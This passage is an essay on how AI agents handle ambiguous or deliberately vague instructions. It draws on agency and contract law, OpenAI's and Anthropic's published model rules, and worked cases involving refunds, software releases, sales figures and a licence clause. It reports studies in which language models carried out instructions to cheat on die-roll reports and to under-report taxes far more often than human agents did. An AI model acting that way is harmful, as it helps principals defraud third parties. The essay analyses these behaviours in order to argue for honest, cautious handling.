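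Later experiments tested whether delegation also shifts the blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one participant choose between two ways of dividing points among four people. The equal split gave everyone 5, and the unequal split gave 9 each to the participant and an intermediary and 1 each to the other two. The participant could also leave the choice to the intermediary. When the intermediary chose the unequal split, the people who lost out mainly punished the intermediary. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Oexl and Grossman extended the design by giving the intermediary only unfair options. Delegating still reduced the delegator's punishment. A principal who leaves her agent to choose between two bad readings of her instructions may likewise escape some of the blame, even where section 2.02 would make her responsible.

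## What an AI should do when a principal wants an instruction left ambiguous

Suppose the film's owner tells an AI system, instead of a human sales agent, to "sell the remaining rights". Courts developed the law of agency for people who earn commissions and can pay damages. A human agent who saw that the owner wanted deniability would charge extra for the risk, but an AI wouldn't. An AI also can't compensate the broadcaster, so a court would probably hold the owner or a company behind the system liable. But the owner can still tell people that the AI misunderstood her, and many will believe it.

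The comparison between AI objectives and incomplete contracts goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). Designers can't write an objective that covers every situation, just as parties can't write a contract that does. A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase, even if nobody mentioned it, because custom and law supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI systems that could work out which terms people would have added.

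That is good advice if the owner forgot about streaming, but it doesn't help the AI decide what to do if she remembers the dispute and would rather not mention it.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The current edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

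The rules on unclear instructions are easiest to see in the edition of 27 October 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) set them out at length. That edition is no longer in force. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar. Under the 2025 rules:

- The model considers the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, it gives a robust answer or makes a safe guess, states its assumptions and asks questions where appropriate.
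- When the model is taking actions for someone, it leans towards caution and tries to limit the irreversible costs of a misunderstanding.
- It assumes that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoids trivial questions. If only some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable, it assumes the user had good intentions.
- If instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. At the same level, a later message replaces an earlier one.
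- By default, the model doesn't mislead users, developers or third parties.

For longer tasks, the model and the user should first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it has to stop for approval.

Anthropic published its constitution for its AI model, Claude, on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. Under the constitution, Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", look for the most plausible meaning, and ask when there is genuine ambiguity. If an operator gives conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should generally follow the cautious one. Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, even through technically true statements,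 and it should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

That last rule is about Claude's own statements. Both sets of rules on unclear instructions treat ambiguity as a problem to solve by inference or by asking, and neither covers a principal who wants an instruction to stay unclear. OpenAI's note on the October 2026 edition, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists new guidance on context, memory, personalisation, human agency and oversight, but doesn't mention intended ambiguity.

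The gap in meaning matters most when the principal wants deniability. Such a principal depends on an agent who takes hints, and an AI that is good at inferring intent will be good at taking them.

### Cheating by setting a goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people ask for when they don't have to spell it out (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls, and reporting higher numbers earned more money. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways: writing explicit rules for what to report after each roll, choosing the data to train it on, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

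*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that about 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they gave an AI explicit rules for reporting, and between 12 and 16 percent were honest when they only had to set it a goal. Participants also cheated more when they chose the AI's training data than when they wrote rules. The pattern was the same whether they had to delegate or chose to.

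To cheat in the die-roll task, someone who writes rules has to tell the machine to report a six after a two, while someone who sets a goal can ask for profit and let the machine work out how to get it. But asking for profit is hard to excuse in this task, because lying is the only way to earn more. A sales manager who asks for higher revenue has an innocent explanation, since there are many honest ways to raise it. Vague goals may therefore be even more tempting at work than in the experiment, though the experiment can't measure how much more. The experiment may also exaggerate the temptation, because its scale from accuracy to profit makes cheating look like one of the approved options.

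In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in their own words for either a large language model or another person. One participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" (quoted in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Scientific American, 2025). The film owner's four words could work similarly.

Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though participants didn't always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. The same pattern appeared in a tax task, in which participants earned money and could reduce their tax by under-reporting their income. Most human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, whereas the models usually complied.

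Adding a ban to the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Bans that named the specific form of cheating worked better than general appeals to ethics, and they worked best when they appeared in the user's own message. A dishonest principal has no reason to write such a ban, so this is little help against one. All the models predate September 2025, so current models may refuse more often. The results about what people ask for are less likely to be outdated.

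### When models ask and when they guess

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real software bug reports and gave what was left to coding agents. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions improved their results by up to 74 percent over working alone. But most of the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones and tended not to ask unless prompted.

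Each problem in *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) was missing one fact, and the model had to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. A model that could solve the complete version of a problem could still pick the wrong question. Models have since become far better at long tasks, but this result is a reason not to assume that their questions have improved as much.

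Models in everyday use do ask for clarification. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that on the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding tool stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This doesn't show whether it asked about the right things.

Models also disagree about what the same rules require. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models behaved very differently in over 70,000 cases. When three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules, they agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

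An AI should therefore be careful about treating its own reading as obvious, since a different model might interpret the instruction differently with equal confidence. The owner could upgrade to a new system that interprets "remaining rights" as including streaming, when the old one did not.

These studies concern instructions that are unclear by accident, or rules that conflict. The simulated user in the coding study answers when asked, but a test of deliberate ambiguity would need users who change the subject.

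### Does section 20 limit an AI to the overlap?

Contract law suggests a cautious rule for an AI that knows its principal reads an instruction differently. The argument runs as follows:

1. When two parties each know that the other reads a term differently, neither can impose its own reading.
2. An AI and its principal can be in that position.
3. An AI has no authority to act beyond what its principal has agreed to.
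4. So the AI may do only what both readings allow.

Premise 1 comes from section 20 of the Restatement, under which the parties might not be bound even where their meanings overlap. That is a small problem here, because an owner who wants the cable rights sold under either reading of the instruction has clearly authorised that sale.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Like a human agent, an AI has no stake in what "remaining rights" means, so it should follow the owner's meaning once it knows what she means. If she means to include streaming and the AI had understood the phrase more narrowly, it would disobey her by acting only where the two meanings overlap. If her meaning is the narrower one, the AI has to stay within it, but that follows from premise 3 without section 20.

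The argument works better when the AI knows the possible readings but not which one the principal holds, or when it has two principals who hold different ones. Only the overlap between the readings is then certainly authorised. Sometimes the readings don't overlap, as when "send it to Jordan" could mean either of two colleagues.

Staying within the overlap isn't neutral either, since leaving streaming unsold gives the broadcaster time to start streaming the film.

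### Does Colfax let an AI guess?

Posner's *Colfax* opinion takes the rival view that people who sign patently unclear wording accept the risk of how a tribunal reads it. This seems to favour a bolder AI, because one could argue that a principal who sends an obviously unclear instruction likewise accepts the risk that the AI will guess wrong.

This argument works only if she saw that the instruction was unclear. Colfax's president had a printed summary to study, whereas people type instructions to an AI in seconds and often don't notice a second meaning. The argument also puts the AI in the place of the tribunal, but a tribunal hears both sides before it decides, and an AI that guesses has heard only a few words from its principal. Finally, Colfax and the union would have had to negotiate their disagreement and might have failed to settle it. An AI can usually settle the question with one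 message to its principal, and when it can, guessing is hard to defend. Lord Justice Goff took much the same view of banks that guess when they could ask.

An AI also risks other people's money. If it sells the streaming rights by mistake, the loss falls on the owner, the broadcaster or the platform that bought them.

The argument succeeds in a narrower set of cases. If the owner writes, "I'm on a plane until tomorrow, so do what you think best, but accept or reject this offer by six", she has accepted the risk of a wrong guess about anything the offer covers, because she knew the AI would have to make the choice.

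An AI might also invoke the forthright negotiator principle, under which a party that states its reading can win against one that keeps silent. It could write, "I take this to include streaming and will sell on Friday unless you object." But the principle depends on the silent party having reason to know the other's reading. A lawyer negotiating a merger reads the other side's messages carefully, but a principal who receives eighty notes a day from AI systems may never see this one, so the AI can't infer much from her silence. She may also keep silent on purpose, to get the sale without having approved it. Such a notice is reasonable before a step she can easily undo, but it doesn't give the AI permission to make a sale she can't reverse.

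### Choosing a response

An AI that notices an ambiguity has roughly five options, and it can combine several of them:

| Response | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A costly mistake and a principal who can answer | Delay, and no use if she avoids answering |
| Do only what both readings allow | Principals who disagree, or a reading that can't be confirmed yet | There may be no overlap, and inaction can favour one side |
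| Take a reversible step | Long tasks, or a principal who hasn't decided | Some steps only look reversible |
| Act and state the reading adopted | Small choices, or a clear grant of discretion | She may read the note too late |
| Decline | One reading is wrongful and the principal won't rule it out | A needless refusal if the innocent reading was the real one |

The cost of asking is often small, but it can be large in the middle of a long task. Suppose an AI is tidying a company's database overnight and has to delete "old accounts". It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that this means closed accounts and a 10 percent chance that it means accounts unused for a year. Restoring wrongly deleted accounts would cost $20,000, so guessing has an expected cost of $2,000. If waiting until morning for an answer costs $500, the AI should wait. Guessing would be cheaper only if the AI were more than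 97.5 percent sure.

Now suppose the AI can archive the accounts instead of deleting them, and undoing a mistake would cost only $300. The expected cost of a guess falls to $30. The AI should archive the closed accounts, leave a question for the morning and carry on with the rest of the work. Anthropic's constitution similarly recommends that during long autonomous tasks, Claude look for ways to ask without stopping, or make its choices clear and reversible, and take special care before doing anything destructive.

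A principal who wants deniability will object to any question about what she meant, because answering would take that deniability away. The AI shouldn't treat this as a reason not to ask. When deciding whether to ask, it should, however, consider losses to the broadcaster or anyone else outside the conversation, even if the principal would never bear them.

The more serious objection to asking is that a principal may have delegated a task to avoid such questions. If the AI asks forty of them and each takes her two minutes, she loses an hour and twenty minutes. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. She may then approve an important request without reading it.

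This is a good objection to asking about every choice, but it is much weaker against asking once about limits. An agreed spending limit and a list of things that need approval can replace dozens of later questions. The principal still grants the same discretion and has only said how far it goes.

### A manager who says "use your judgement"

A shop's support manager gives an AI 300 overdue refund requests and tells it to clear them and use its judgement. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Twenty-five customers missed the deadline by a few days, and their refunds would cost about $60 each.

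The manager has let the AI decide what counts as a reasonable exception. Her instruction is vague but not deliberately ambiguous, because she and the AI don't hold different readings of it. Asking her about each of the 25 customers would hand the work back to her. The AI should choose a sensible rule, such as accepting requests up to a week late, apply it to everyone and send her a list of the exceptions. The exceptions would cost the shop at most $1,500. She may later decide that she would have been stricter, but that is a risk of delegating the decision.

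Another customer wants $9,000 for an order placed four months ago. The AI should use its judgement and check with the manager about this one, since it would cost six times as much as all the other exceptions together and the manager probably wasn't thinking of anything like it.

Discretion also has limits that the manager can't extend by being vague. If she adds that she wants to keep refunds low, the AI can reasonably refuse late requests, but it can't invent reasons to refuse valid ones. An AI that treated her remark as permission to cheat would behave like the machines in the die-roll task.

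### Two executives who agreed only on the wording

A software company's heads of sales and product jointly instruct an AI to "release the new version to key customers on Friday". The head of sales has said in a meeting that "key customers" means the 40 largest accounts, and the head of product has said it means the six customers who agreed to test the software. They heard each other's interpretations, but neither conceded. All six test customers are among the 40.

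The AI knows what each executive means, but it can't treat either meaning alone as its principal's. It therefore can't decide what to do by following the principal's intent, and the argument from overlap is strongest here. Both executives want the six test customers to have the software on Friday, so the AI can send it to them. It can also prepare the other 34 releases without sending them, which keeps the wider reading possible.

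OpenAI's 2025 rule that a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level would produce a bad result here if applied mechanically. If both executives write as users, the AI would follow whoever writes last on Thursday night. The rule makes sense when one person changes her mind, but it shouldn't let either of two people cancel a joint decision. The AI should first find out whether one of them has authority over releases, since under Anthropic's constitution different users can have authority over different matters, much as in a human organisation.

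If neither outranks the other on this point, the AI should write to both together. It can ask whether to release to the six on Friday and hold the others until both approve, without making them settle what "key customers" means. The head of sales can accept this without conceding that the phrase means six, and the test results may make the argument unnecessary. This preserves the benefit of the ambiguous wording, which let two people who disagreed start work.

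The head of sales could fairly complain that holding back 34 customers gives the head of product what she wanted. The complaint is strongest if waiting would do harm, for example if some customers will cancel unless they get the software on Friday. The AI should then tell both executives about that harm before the deadline, or take the question to someone they both report to. It still shouldn't choose the wider release, because the company can't easily recall the software from 34 customers if the head of product was right to worry.

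### A boss who wants the sales figures "fixed"

A sales director tells an AI to "fix the third-quarter figures before the board sees them". The figures show sales of $4.6 million, against a target of $5 million. "Fix" could mean correcting errors or making the total reach the target.

The AI should start with the innocent reading, following OpenAI's rule about good intentions. Spreadsheets often contain errors, and it would be unreasonable to accuse the director of fraud because of one common verb. If the AI finds an unrecorded sale of $50,000 and corrects the total to $4.65 million, it should report exactly what it changed and why.

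The director replies, "That's not fixed. You know what I need." The AI asks whether any other sales are missing, and he tells it to stop asking and sort it out. His refusal to explain is much stronger evidence than his first message, because an honest director who thought the figures were wrong would have every reason to say which ones.

Unlike in the refunds case, the AI's only reason to ask here is to find out whether there is more honest work to do. No answer could authorise the dishonest reading, because adding $350,000 of imaginary sales would be wrong even if the director openly told the AI to do it. So once the director has refused to answer, further questions achieve nothing.

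The AI should keep the genuine correction, which both readings allow, and decline to go further. It should say plainly that it found no support for a higher figure and hasn't changed anything else. Making the correction without comment would be safer than falsifying the accounts, but the director might believe that the AI had taken the hint and present the figures on that basis.

A written refusal also makes the director's vagueness less useful to him. He can't easily claim that the AI misunderstood a harmless request when the record shows that it offered him the harmless version and he rejected it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should not act as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative, such as by whistleblowing. It seems right, then, for the AI not to go to the board on its own initiative when it has seen only two evasive messages, since the director may have a foolish reason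 for them rather than a criminal one. But if a board member asks the AI about the figures, it shouldn't mislead her.

If an AI refuses after one evasive reply, the director can still get the figures changed by naming one real sale that the AI has missed. Some people will say that such an AI is too suspicious to be useful, but an honest director only has to add a sentence of explanation, and the refusal prevents a dishonest director from carrying out the scheme.

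### A negotiator who wants an ambiguous clause

In the last case, the AI receives a clear instruction to draft an ambiguous contract. The film's owner tells it to use the words "television rights" in the licence and not to define them.

If the broadcaster knows how the owner reads the term and would still rather sign, the AI can draft the clause. Nobody is deceived, and Anthropic's rule against deliberate vagueness doesn't seem to apply, because the AI isn't using the clause to tell the broadcaster anything false or to hide its client's position.

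Before drafting the clause, the AI should explain the legal risks to the owner, as a good lawyer would, and ask whether she would prefer a cable-only licence. If she still wants the ambiguous wording, the choice is hers. The AI should also suggest keeping a dated record showing that the two sides still disagree, which the seller in the United Rentals merger lacked.

Now suppose the contract has the same wording, but the broadcaster believes everyone agrees on what it means. One of its managers has mentioned that the film will go on its streaming service. The owner tells the AI to say nothing, get the contract signed and object later.

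An AI that followed OpenAI's 2025 rules closely might decide that it could keep quiet on the owner's instructions. The rules cover misleading third parties and count deliberately withholding information as a form of lying, but they define that kind of lying by its effect on the *user's* understanding, and the owner already understands the situation. The rule is also a default that a user can explicitly override. Anthropic's constitution leaves less room for silence because its ban on deception extends to anyone Claude interacts with and covers false impressions created by technically true statements.

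The owner's AI can keep her lowest acceptable price secret, because the broadcaster knows she has one and doesn't expect to hear it. But the broadcaster has no similar warning about the meaning of "television". If it asks the AI to confirm that the rights clause is settled, even replying "yes, no changes from our side" would help to mislead it.

The owner also has a selfish reason to speak. If she stays silent and the broadcaster can prove what she knew, it would get the streaming rights under section 201 of the Restatement, and her instructions to the AI would be excellent proof. She is better off raising the point, even if the two sides then sign the same ambiguous words.

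If she insists on the ambush after hearing this, the AI should refuse to send messages that encourage the broadcaster's mistake, and tell her so. It shouldn't write to the broadcaster without her knowledge, because she is entitled to end the negotiation, hire someone else or change her mind. If the broadcaster asks directly whether the licence includes streaming, the AI can reply that it isn't authorised to answer and that the broadcaster should get the owner's position in writing before signing.
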